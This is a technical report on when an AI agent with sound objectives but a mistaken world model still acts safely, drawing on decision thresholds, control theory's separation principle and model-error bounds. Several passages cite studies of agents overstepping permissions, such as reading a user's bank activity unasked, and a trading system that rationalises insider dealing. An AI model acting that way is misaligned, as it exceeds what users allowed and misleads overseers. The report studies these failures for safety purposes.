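# When an AI agent with good values stays safe despite a mistaken world model

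## Values, beliefs and what it means for a policy to be safe

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by editing files, sending messages, placing orders or running equipment. It can do harm because it has the wrong goals, or because it has the right goals but mistaken beliefs about the world, like a careful doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient whose allergy was never recorded. This report is about the second kind of failure. In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, engineers study an older and more exact related problem, which is when they can design the part of a machine that estimates the world separately from the part that acts on the estimate. If an agent's values and beliefs could be separated that cleanly, one team could get the values right and leave the beliefs to another.

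### Objective, model and planner

An agent's objective, u, scores outcomes as better or worse. Its world model, m, is its account of how the world works and what its actions will cause. A planner, P, turns u and m into a policy, P(u, m), which maps the agent's observations to its actions.

The planner comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), who asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how to infer what people want from what they do. Their planner maps a reward function to a policy and includes all the biases of the person it describes, including false beliefs. Here, the false beliefs are in m instead. Economists use a similar form. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence*, the decision rule is h = T(f, g, V), where f is how the environment evolves, g is how actions affect it, and V is the payoff. Together, f and g correspond to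 m, and V corresponds to u. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of a good objective with a bad model. It simulates optimism or the illusion of control by changing only the probabilities of moving from one state to another, while leaving the simulated person's reward the same.

Write m\* for the true world. The agent plans in m, but its actions land in m\*, so m\* is where safety has to be judged. Call a policy safe if its expected harm in m\* stays within a limit fixed beforehand. The question is then:

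*If P(u, m\*) is safe in m\*, for which mistaken models m′ is P(u, m′) also safe in m\*?*

The opening condition excludes any agent that would do harm even with perfect knowledge, since its fault lies in u or P. It is stricter than the AI researcher Paul Christiano's intent alignment, which requires only that an AI try to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. If the mistaken model m′ leads to the same policy as the true model m\*, the mistake is harmless. A mistake can also change the policy but leave it safe, as when an agent overestimates a danger and does nothing.

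### An act with a threshold

Suppose an agent can delete a set of old backups to free some space. Nobody can undo the deletion. If nobody needs the backups the agent gains 1, if somebody does it loses 999, and if it leaves them alone it gains and loses nothing. With a chance p of harm, deleting is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 999 = 1 − 1000p,

which is positive only when p is below 0.001. With a gain g and a loss L the threshold is g / (g + L).

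Medicine has long used this reasoning. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a sore throat once a streptococcal infection is likely enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm. The threshold is the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold model revisited* traces the formula to Pauker and Kassirer. The same arithmetic applies to the agent with the backups, except that the agent acts below its threshold rather than above it.

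Now let the true chance of harm be 0.01. An agent that knows this leaves the backups alone. An agent with exactly the same values that believes 0.0005 expects to gain 0.5, so it deletes them, and the true expected result is a loss of 9. Other combinations turn out differently:

| True chance of harm | Believed chance | What the agent does | True expected result | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
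| 0.01 | 0.0005 | deletes | −9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | refrains | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | refrains | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0011 | 0.0009 | deletes | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0001 | deletes | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | refrains | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that puts the chance at 0.9 is wrong by a factor of ninety and loses nothing, while one that puts it at 0.0005 is wrong by a factor of twenty and loses 9. So the distance between a belief and the truth is a poor guide to safety. A mistaken belief causes a loss only when it and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the size of the loss then depends only on how far the *truth* lies from the threshold. The statistician George Box put it this way: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad" (quoted in Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, 2020).

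If "safe" means that the true expected result is not negative, we can say exactly which beliefs are safe for this one act. When the true chance is 0.01, beliefs above 0.001 are safe and those below it are unsafe. When the true chance is under 0.001, every belief is safe, because the worst the agent can do is miss a gain of at most 1.

This margin for error is large, but it depends on the decision. The agent that believes the chance of harm is 0.002 when it is really 0.01 did no harm in the example above. If it faces a different act with the same chance of harm but a loss of 199 instead of 999, the threshold is 0.005. The agent now acts, and the true expected result is a loss of 1. An agent that makes thousands of decisions with one model will meet many thresholds, and an error is harmless only if none of them lies between the believed probability and the true one.

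### Four ways to be wrong

A friend looking after a house for a week can have four kinds of mistaken belief. If she thinks the stove is off when it is on, she is wrong about the *present state*. If she sees an oil fire and throws water on it, not knowing that water spreads burning oil, she is wrong about *how the world works*. If the owner asks her to clear his desk and she throws out papers he wanted stacked, she is wrong about *what the operator wants*. If she opens his post and logs in to his bank account to pay a bill on time, she is right that he wants the bill paid but wrong about *what is permitted*.

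AI agents can make all four kinds of error. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, which is an error about the present state. It also describes a system that designs a new compound without foreseeing how destructive it is, which is an error about how the world works.

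Errors about permission are the least familiar of the four, perhaps because people seldom state permissions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent must infer it from context and can do damage even while completing its task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. In one, the agent phoned the airport without being asked, and in another it read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Some breaches hurt nobody. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which collects 44 real cases of well-meaning agents exceeding their instructions, gives the example of an agent that reacts, unasked, to its own proposed change to some shared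 code. Whether that counts as unsafe depends on whether the limit on harm covers broken permissions or only their consequences.

An agent's state estimate is its best guess about the present condition of the world, given a model and its observations. This estimate can be wrong even when the model is perfect, because observations are noisy, and P(u, m\*) already allows for that. The model itself is wrong if, for example, the agent misjudges how noisy its sensors are and so trusts a guess that it should doubt. Errors about what the operator wants and permits are errors in m only if u refers to the operator. A house-sitter whose objective is to do what the owner wants, within what he allows, can learn his wishes as facts about the world. If her objective is an empty desk, learning his wishes will not stop her from clearing away his papers.

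It is hard to say how often each of the four kinds of error occurs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,623 failures that users had reported on Reddit into 23 categories. Acting outside the scope of the task made up 7.5 percent, taking consequential steps without asking 4.2 percent, misstating the condition of the environment 3.2 percent, and sticking to an outdated plan 0.5 percent. These shares do not measure the frequency of the four errors. The study left out plain failures of ability, which would include many errors about how the world works, and when 73 experienced users were asked which failures they had met, their ranking bore no relation to the one from Reddit. The categories also describe what an agent did rather than why, so an agent that oversteps may have misread its permission or may have read it correctly and gone ahead.

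### Being uncertain and being wrong

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses Hansen and Marinacci's division of uncertainty into risk, ambiguity and misspecification. A gambler drawing a ball from an urn faces *risk* if she knows what the urn contains but not which ball will come out. She also faces *ambiguity* if she knows only that 30 of the 90 balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in some unknown mix, because one of the mixes is right and she can't tell which. If someone has slipped in a green ball, she faces *misspecification*, because every mix she is considering is wrong. Formenti treats misspecification as an attitude, a refusal to assume that the truth is among one's hypotheses. In what follows, a misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth, whether or not the agent suspects it.

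An agent whose beliefs are mostly wrong can still act safely if it gives enough weight to the truth. In the backups example, the true chance of harm is 0.01, and the agent deletes only if it estimates the chance to be below 0.001. An agent that gives 94 percent weight to 0.0005 and 6 percent to the true value reaches an estimate of about 0.00107, so it refrains. An agent that considers only the values 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0008 will delete however it spreads its belief among them, because its estimate is always below 0.001. More data will not help. After seeing ten thousand earlier deletions, of which a hundred did harm, it settles on 0.0008, the closest of its options to the true value, and deletes with confidence.

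*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that the true world is ordinarily missing from the hypotheses of any agent inside the world it reasons about. Theorists often assume *realizability*, which means that the agent's starting beliefs give the true world at least some probability. But an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold an exact model of it. Without realizability, an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but it loses other guarantees. Its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may get causes wrong, which matters more to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that even a huge list of hypotheses can leave out the true world. AIXI, an idealised agent, considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is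 not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is missing from its list.

An agent can allow for the possibility that its whole list is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues work out a rule for this. The agent rates each act by its worst case over all probability distributions, including ones outside its list Q, but adds a penalty for straying from Q:

V = minimum over p of [ expected value under p + λ × distance from p to Q ]

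Here p is a distribution over outcomes, and a large λ means that the agent trusts its models. Suppose that its only model gives a 0.0005 chance of harm, and that distance is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With λ at 1000, deleting the backups is worth about 0.14, so the agent deletes them. With λ at 500, the worst case puts the chance of harm near 0.0037 and deleting is worth about −0.6, so the agent refrains. It would also refrain if 0.0005 were correct, and would then miss the benefit of a worthwhile deletion. This approach doesn't help an agent that is confident in a wrong model, because such an agent has a large λ.

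### What an observer can tell

Someone who sees the agent delete the backups cannot tell whether a false belief or bad values led it to do so. This agent has a false belief, but an agent with bad values could act the same way. If it knows the chance of harm is 0.01 but counts the harm as a loss of only 50, it expects to gain 0.49 and deletes the backups too.

Watching more choices helps if the agent is rational. As Formenti recounts, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that when preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities and (up to scale) one set of values fit them. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of rationality and show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so the policy alone does not reveal the reward. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this, since an agent with the opposite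 reward and an inverted planner is about as simple. To tell whether u or m is at fault, an observer needs evidence from outside the behaviour or an assumption about how the agent plans.

Shah and colleagues distinguish *misalignment*, where an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from *mistakes*, where the AI does not know it is causing harm. If an AI tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so, that is a mistake. This distinction is similar to the one between u and m, but not identical. Shah and colleagues describe a trading system that training rewards for profit and punishes for insider dealing only when it is caught. The system ends up "honestly" believing that its trades are legitimate. They class this as misalignment because the cause lies in the training, but in the notation used here, the system's objective u could be fine and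 its model m false.

They also think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misalignment or misuse, and they leave mistakes out of their plan. They argue that defences against attackers should also stop blunders, and that ordinary safety engineering has worked well against human error. The exceptions they allow are research that accidentally discovers a dangerous technology and military use under competitive pressure. This argument is reasonable, but it only supports expecting other safeguards to catch an unsafe P(u, m′), and it leaves open which mistaken models produce one.

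### Four terms from control theory

Control theory has exact answers for problems more forgiving than the backup example. A heater that keeps a room at 20 degrees uses *feedback*. It repeatedly measures the temperature and adjusts its output, so later readings can correct earlier errors. A deletion can't be corrected this way. The room is a *linear system* if effects are proportional and add up, so that twice the heat gives twice the warming. With the coefficient in QuantEcon's example, a room 2 degrees too warm would, if left alone and undisturbed, be 1.8 degrees too warm at the next reading. A *quadratic cost* is a penalty proportional to the square of the error, so the penalty for being 2 degrees off is four times that for being 1 degree off, and it never jumps. *Gaussian noise* is random disturbance that follows the bell curve, with small draughts common and large ones rare. Under the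 separation principle, engineers can design the estimator and the controller independently without losing performance when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian and the model is correct.

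## When estimation and control can be designed separately

Suppose a boat has to stay over a mark while gusts push it around and its satellite receiver gives a slightly wrong position. An estimator estimates the boat's position, and a controller sets the engine power. If the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian, this is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, and the separation principle applies.

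### From economic planning to control theory

The economists Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) proved an early version of this result. As QuantEcon recounts, they showed that a planner with a linear system and a quadratic payoff can first solve her problem as though she knew the future, then replace the future values with her best forecasts.

This works because, when a cost is quadratic, the action with the lowest expected cost is the one that would be best if the uncertain quantity equalled its average. Mahajan's *Linear Systems* credits this result to Simon. Suppose the boat is x metres from the mark, a push moves it by u, and the cost is (x + u)². If x is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the expected cost is (3 + u)² + 1. The 1 is the variance of x, which no push changes, so the best push is −3, the same as if the boat were known to be at 3.

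Simon and Theil's planner sees her own situation and is uncertain only about outside influences. In 1961 P. D. Joseph and J. T. Tou extended the idea to a controller that has only noisy measurements of its own state. In 1968 Murray Wonham gave a proof for continuous time, where the controller measures and acts without pause.

The continuous case is easy to get wrong. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that many early authors assumed "without further investigation" that the controller's actions have no effect on the accuracy of the estimate. The assumption is correct, but it needs a proof, because a nonlinear controller might extract extra information from the data. Huibert Kwakernaak and Raphael Sivan, in their textbook, proved the theorem for linear rules and then claimed it "without qualification" for all control rules. Wonham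 proved the missing step, but only under strong assumptions. One is that there are as many independent measurements as quantities to estimate, which excludes a boat that has to infer its speed from its position.

Georgiou and Lindquist's proof covers any feedback rule under which each possible run of the noise leads to exactly one course of events. It also allows the noise to jump. They acknowledge that it is often hard to check whether a rule meets this condition.

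### The proof for one variable

In discrete time the whole argument fits on a page. Let x(t) be the boat's distance from the mark at step t, y(t) the receiver's reading and u(t) the engine's push. (The letters follow control theory, so u is now an action rather than the agent's objective.)

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

The number a is the fraction of the boat's offset that carries over to the next step, and b is how far one unit of push moves the boat. The gust w and the receiver error v have mean zero and variances W and V, and are independent of each other and of everything earlier. Each step adds a penalty of q x² + r u², where q weights the offset and r weights the push. The agent knows all six constants and wants to minimize the long-run average penalty.

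Begin with an agent that can see x. Ending a step off the mark makes later steps more expensive, and we can summarise all that future expense as a price c on the squared offset. The price has to satisfy

c = q + a²rc / (r + b²c),

which is a simple case of the Riccati equation. Now define k = abc / (r + b²c). Completing the square shows that for any push whatever,

q x² + r u² + expected c x(t+1)² = c x² + cW + (r + b²c)(u + kx)².

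If we add this up over many steps, the c x² terms cancel from one step to the next. For any policy that keeps the boat from drifting off without limit, this leaves

average cost = cW + (r + b²c) × average of (u + kx)².

The agent can make the last term zero by choosing u = −kx. This rule is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, and k is the control gain.

An agent that cannot see x has to work from its readings and its record of past pushes. Let x̂ be the average value of x given all of these, let e = x − x̂ be the error, and let s be the average of e². The agent knows x̂ when it chooses u, and e averages zero whatever the readings were, so the square splits in two:

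average cost = cW + (r + b²c)k²s + (r + b²c) × average of (u + kx̂)².

The cW term comes from the gusts, and the term with s comes from poor sight. Only the final term contains the push, and setting u = −kx̂ makes that term zero.

This settles the matter only if the push cannot change s, which early authors did not prove. The agent knows a, b and its own past pushes, so it can subtract the effect of those pushes from every reading. This leaves the reading it would have had with the engine off. Whatever the agent has done, its log reduces to the same engine-off log, so it learns as much about the gusts under one policy as under any other. In continuous time, the push may depend on a reading that the same push is already affecting, and this circularity made the proof hard. Georgiou and Lindquist show that even a short delay in processing the data removes this circularity.

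A control problem has no dual effect when actions do not affect the accuracy of later estimates. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) gives the classical condition that the distribution of the estimation error must not depend on past actions.

With Gaussian noise, the *Kalman filter* computes x̂. It predicts the next position as a x̂ + b u, compares the prediction with the new reading, and corrects it by a fraction f of the difference. The prediction misses by a e + w. The push has dropped out, because it moves the boat and the prediction equally. The variance of this miss is d = a²s + W, and the best fraction is

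f = d / (d + V), which leaves an error variance of s = (1 − f)d.

So the control gain k depends on a, b, q and r, while the filter gain f depends on a, W and V. A better receiver changes only f, and more expensive fuel changes only k. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the same proof for many variables in continuous time, and the two gains separate in the same way.

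Lee also distinguishes this result about cost from one about stability. Without noise, an offset is multiplied by a − bk at each step if the estimate is right, and an estimation error is multiplied by (1 − f)a. Neither factor depends on the other's gain, so if the controller and the estimator are each stable alone, the combination is stable too. This doesn't show that the combination has the lowest cost, so the longer argument is still necessary.

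### The numbers when every constant is 1

When a, b, q, r, W and V are all 1, the equation for c becomes c² = c + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618. The control gain is then 1.618 / 2.618 = 0.618. The filter's equations have the same form, so d is 1.618, and both f and s are 0.618.

With a control gain of 0.618, an agent that thinks it is 1 metre east of the mark pushes 0.618 metres west. It leaves the remaining 0.382 metres for later because effort costs money too. With a filter gain of 0.618, if the reading is 1 metre further east than predicted, the agent moves its estimate 0.618 metres east and attributes the rest to receiver error.

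With perfect sight, the average loss per step is 1.618, of which 1.171 comes from being off the mark and 0.447 from effort. It can't be zero because a new gust arrives at every step. Noisy observation raises the average loss by 0.618 to 2.236. The agent uses exactly as much effort as before, so the whole increase comes from being further off the mark. If the agent skipped the filter and applied the same control gain to the raw reading, the average loss would be 2.618.

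These gains are for a task with no end. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) works out the gains for a task with a last step. Counted backwards from the end, they are 0, 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13, all ratios of Fibonacci numbers. The gain is zero at the last step because nothing after it counts, and it is already 0.615 at the fourth-last step.

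Changing one constant at a time shows which half of the design depends on what:

| Constants | Control gain | Filter gain | Cost with perfect sight | Added by noisy observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |
| receiver noise V = 6 | 0.618 | 0.333 | 1.618 | 2 |
| price of effort r = 6 | 0.333 | 0.618 | 3 | 0.618 |
| carry-over a = 2 | 1.618 | 0.809 | 4.236 | 11.09 |

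With the noisier receiver, the agent gives each reading less weight but responds to its estimate just as strongly. In the last row, an offset doubles at every step unless the engine corrects it. Both gains change because the estimator and the controller both use a.

### Separation without certainty equivalence

Writers often use "separation" and "certainty equivalence" interchangeably. Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* uses "separation principle" for both estimating the state while ignoring the control problem and then using the estimate as if it were the actual state. The first step is separation, and the second is certainty equivalence, which is a stronger requirement.

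The backups from the previous section show how separation differs from certainty equivalence. The agent knows there is a 0.01 chance that somebody needs them. One person could work out that chance without knowing what the backups are worth, and another could work out the threshold of 0.001 without knowing the chance, so separation holds. But the agent's single best guess is that nobody needs the backups, since this is 99 percent likely. A certainty-equivalent agent treats that guess as true and deletes them, for an expected loss of 9. Its values and model are both right, but it causes harm because it ignores the 1 percent chance that somebody needs them.

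Under Wonham's theorem, separation can also hold without certainty equivalence. The theorem covers costs that are not quadratic. The best action still depends only on the state estimate, but the rule for choosing it may differ from the one that would be best if the state were observed directly.

In problems with many steps, an agent can always replace its history with a probability for each possible state. Even then, the estimator and controller can't always be designed separately, because the controller's designer may need to know how informative later observations will be. Computing the best policy is also PSPACE-hard, as Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, so no known method handles all large cases in reasonable time. They therefore study a shortcut called certainty equivalence, in which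 the agent takes the policy that would be best if it could see the state and applies it to an estimate of the state. Their analysis allows any estimate and doesn't require a linear system or a quadratic cost. The resulting policy is usually not optimal, so they bound how much worse than optimal it can be.

For a single decision, their bound is

extra cost ≤ 2 × F(η),

where η is the expected distance between the estimate and the true state, and F(η) is the most that an error of that size can change the cost of an action. For the backups, count "needed" and "not needed" as a distance of 1 apart. The best guess is then wrong by 0.01 on average, and deleting costs 1000 more in one condition than in the other. This gives a ceiling of 2 × 1000 × 0.01 = 20, and the actual loss is 9.

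Over many steps, the bound also depends on how far an error spreads. Suppose that shifting the state by one unit changes each step's cost and the next state by at most 1 each, and that the sensor is never off by more than ε. The bound over T steps is then 2εT², or 200ε for ten steps. If a shift in the state can double at each step, the bound for ten steps is about 6,100ε. Certainty equivalence is therefore a reasonable shortcut when estimates are good and small errors have small consequences. The agent in the backup example has a good estimate, but a small chance of error has a large consequence. As Bozkurt and colleagues point out, an agent that uses certainty equivalence also never takes on extra cost to check the state before it acts.

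### What each condition rules out

*Linear dynamics* exclude anything that saturates, sticks or breaks. A real engine has a maximum push, and the push given by the rule u = −kx̂ will sometimes exceed it. The sensor has to be linear too. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) shows that when a sensor's readings depend on the action multiplied by the state, the separated controller can be a local maximum of the cost, so a small change in either direction would lower the cost.

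A *quadratic cost* rises smoothly, so it can't represent the sudden loss from hitting a wall. If there is a quay wall 3 metres east of the mark, a captain who is unsure of her position should keep further west than one who is sure of it, even if their best estimates agree. The LQG controller doesn't adjust for uncertainty in this way. In the table above, raising the receiver noise from 1 to 6 more than triples the error variance, from 0.618 to 2, but the control gain stays the same.

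The noise has to be *additive*, meaning that gusts of the same typical size arrive whatever the agent does. Engines often don't meet this condition, because a hard push may go wrong by more than a gentle one. If each push of size u has a random error with a standard deviation of u, and every other constant is 1, the best control gain with perfect sight falls from 0.618 to 0.414. The controller's designer then has to know about the noise too. In discrete time, the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal derive separation from a linear model and a quadratic cost alone. Without Gaussian noise, the control rule still uses x̂, but the Kalman filter generally no longer computes it exactly.

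The theorem also requires a single decision maker that remembers everything. *Combining Learning and Control in Linear Systems* (Malikopoulos, 2023) calls these conditions a classical information structure and perfect recall. The proof relied on them when the agent subtracted its past pushes from its readings. An agent cannot do this if it has deleted its records of those pushes, or if some of the pushes came from another agent that keeps a separate log. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that when two controllers do not share what they know, a nonlinear rule can beat every linear one, even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

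### The model has to be correct

The remaining condition in the LQG problem is that the agent knows exactly how the state evolves, how its actions affect the state, and how large the gusts and receiver errors usually are. This condition matters most for an agent with good values and mistaken beliefs, because the theorem covers ignorance about where the boat is but not a false belief about how the boat moves.

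Suppose that the agent believes a′ and b′ when the true values are a and b. Its prediction now misses by

a e + (a − a′) x̂ + (b − b′) u + w.

The two middle terms are zero if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the agent's own pushes affect its estimation error, which may no longer average zero. Subtracting the effect the model predicts for past pushes also no longer recovers the log that would have been recorded with the engine off. The proof then fails at the step where the cost splits.

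In an extreme case, a mechanic has fitted the propeller backwards, so b is −1 while the agent believes it is 1. All the other constants are 1. Each correction drives the boat further from the mark, and its distance eventually grows by about 43 percent a step. The agent's estimate of its own error variance stays at 0.618, because the filter computes it from a, W and V alone, without checking it against the readings. The weights q and r still match exactly what the owner wants. Smaller errors can also matter. The engineer John Doyle showed in 1978 that an LQG design can have an arbitrarily small margin for model error.

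The boat also shows that separating estimation from control is different from separating beliefs from values, because the controller depends on both beliefs and values. Its gain depends on q and r, which express what the owner wants, and on a and b, which describe the world. In QuantEcon's version, too, the rule for choosing actions depends on the payoff and on how actions work, and only the forecasting of outside influences is separate. So a team that got the objective exactly right would still need a correct world model before it could design the controller.

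An agent that is merely unsure about its propeller is in a better position. Bozkurt and colleagues treat an unknown constant as an extra part of the state, with a known probability for each value. If the smoothness conditions hold, their bound then applies to an agent that gives some weight to b = −1, but not to one that is certain of b = 1, because the bound measures estimation errors using the true probabilities.

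Malikopoulos tries to recover a form of separation when the model and the actual system differ. The designer computes a control strategy in advance for a range of possible behaviours of the actual system, then runs the model and the system side by side and learns from the data. He proves that the strategy is optimal for the actual system once the agent knows the joint probabilities of the model's and the system's states, given the data. This premise is demanding because the agent must learn how the actual system behaves before the guarantee applies. He also assumes that the objective function, the sensor equations and the noise distributions are known from the start, so only the model's dynamics may be wrong.

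## How much model error a separately designed controller tolerates

Most model errors are less extreme than a backwards propeller. When a model of a boat has one wrong constant, we can calculate exactly how much an error of each size worsens the controller's performance.

### One wrong constant

Give the boat from the previous section a perfect receiver, so that the agent sees its distance x from the mark. The agent believes that every constant is 1, so it uses the control gain 0.618. It is right about everything except the engine, whose true strength is b. After each push a fraction 1 − 0.618b of the offset remains, and the average cost per step is

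(1 + 0.618²) / (1 − (1 − 0.618b)²).

An agent that knew b would choose a better gain and pay less:

| True engine strength | Cost with gain 0.618 | Lowest possible cost | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | grows without limit | 1.62 | no limit |
| 0.33 | 3.74 | 3.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.64 | 2.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 5.11 | 1.10 | 4.01 |
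| 3.2 | 31.3 | 1.09 | 30.3 |
| above 3.24 | grows without limit | below 1.09 | no limit |

If the engine is 1.5 times as strong as the agent believes, the mistake adds about 4 percent to the cost. The boat still does better than the agent expected, because a stronger engine is useful even to an agent that misjudges it. At three times the believed strength, every push overshoots, and a boat 1 metre east of the mark ends up 0.85 metres west of it. Above 3.24 times, each push leaves the boat farther from the mark than it was before.

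The direction of the error matters as much as its size. True strengths of 3 and 0.33 both differ from the believed strength by a factor of three, but the first error adds twenty times as much loss as the second. A weak engine is slow, but it still brings the boat back. Overestimating one's own strength isn't always the safer error, though. If offsets double at each step unless the engine corrects them (a = 2), the agent's gain is 1.618, and the boat is stable only when the true strength lies between 0.62 and 1.85, so an engine at 60 percent of its believed strength can't correct the offsets fast enough.

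### Why small errors are cheap

The completed square from the proof of separation also gives the price of a wrong gain. If k is the gain the agent uses and k\* is the best gain for the true boat, then

extra cost = (r + b²c) × (k − k\*)² × average of x².

The middle factor is a square, so a small error in the gain adds very little cost. The extra cost is 0.0023 if the true strength is 1.1 and 0.0090 if it is 1.2, about four times as much for twice the error. The last factor makes the extra cost high for large errors, because the average of x² grows without limit as the boat approaches instability.

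*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that this holds for any number of variables. The agent fits a model to data and applies certainty equivalence to it, designing the controller as if the model were exact. Once the model error ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². The paper proves the same for an agent with a noisy sensor. But no single threshold for ε works for every system. If an engine's true strength is 0.01, for example, an error of 0.01 can lead the agent to believe it has no engine.

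The constant can also be very large. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives a bound on the extra cost of at most 142 × P⁸ times the squared model error, where P measures the cost of controlling the system. For the boat, P is c, or 1.618, so the guaranteed constant is about 6,700. The actual constant for an error in the engine's strength is about 0.23. The loss does grow with the square of the error, but the bound greatly overstates its size.

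A designer who expects larger errors can plan for them. Suppose she knows only that the engine's strength is between 1 and 3. A gain of 0.5 gives the lowest worst-case cost, which is 1.67 at either end of the range. Compared with a gain of 0.618, the cost is 3 percent higher if the strength is 1 and two thirds lower if it is 3. Mania and colleagues find the same tradeoff in general. A robust controller from earlier work by Dean and colleagues tolerates larger errors than certainty equivalence does, but its guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε. Certainty equivalence is the better choice for an agent whose model is already good, but the agent needs some independent way to know that its model is good.

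### Learning while controlling

An agent can improve its model as it works, for instance by adding small random pushes and observing their effects. Its *regret* is how much more total loss it has accumulated after T steps than an agent that knew the correct model from the start.

Test pushes of variance n² add roughly n² to the loss at each step, or Tn² over T steps. They reduce the squared model error to about 1/(Tn²). Because the loss from model error grows with the square of the error, the remaining error adds about 1/n² over T steps. The total, Tn² + 1/n², is smallest when n² = 1/√T, which gives a regret of about 2√T. If the loss were instead proportional to the error, the same calculation would give a regret of about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the regret after a million steps is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

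Simchowitz and Foster prove that no method can improve on √T in general, because good control hides model errors. An agent that believes a = b = 1 and uses the gain 0.618 expects 0.382 of each offset to remain. If the truth is a = 1.618 and b = 2, the same fraction remains. The agent's predictions are right at every step, but its loss is 1.618 per step when it could be 1.564. To find this out, it has to stop using the gain it thinks is best, which adds to its loss.

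Some hidden errors do no harm. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) calls a model error *invisible* if it doesn't change the data the agent collects under the best controller, and *harmless* if a small error of that kind has no appreciable effect on the cost. If effort is free, the best gain is a/b, which cancels the whole offset in one push. The invisible errors are then those that multiply a and b by the same factor. This leaves a/b unchanged, so they are harmless. When every invisible error is harmless, regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of T. Going from ten thousand steps to a million then roughly doubles regret, whereas growth with √T would multiply it by ten.

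If the cost function penalizes effort, knowing only the ratio a/b is no longer enough to control the boat optimally, because the best gain is no longer a/b. Whether the agent needs to know a and b separately therefore depends on the cost function. Someone who fits the model without knowing the objective can't tell which errors are worth removing.

### When errors build up over many steps

Feedback lets the boat correct for errors, but in many tasks recovery is impossible. Computer scientists describe such tasks with a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. The process can be nonlinear and can contain states that the agent can't leave.

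The standard result on model error in this setting is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let each later step count γ times as much as the one before, so that the agent in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Suppose that the agent's model has the rewards right but puts a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The lemma says that the agent's forecast of how well any given policy will do is wrong by at most

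γδ / (1 − γ)².

The horizon enters as a square, because an early error displaces the agent for all the steps that follow. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some errors twice. Once the forecast has gone completely wrong, it can't go any further wrong. Their replacement is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

and no smaller bound is possible. With δ at 1 percent, the two compare as follows:

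| Steps ahead | Highest possible total reward | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a thousand steps, the original bound is ten times the largest possible error. The tight bound still allows large errors. Lobel and Parr prove that it is tight with a two-state process in which one state gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives none, and neither leads to the other. The second model differs only in having a 1 percent chance per step of moving from the good state to the bad one. An agent that overlooks this chance predicts each step almost correctly, but over a hundred steps it gets about half the reward it expects.

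These figures concern the forecast for one policy. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice as much, because it may overrate the policy it picks by the full amount and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) makes the same argument and separates the error that comes from misjudging how people in a given state will respond from the error that comes from misjudging which states they will be in by then.

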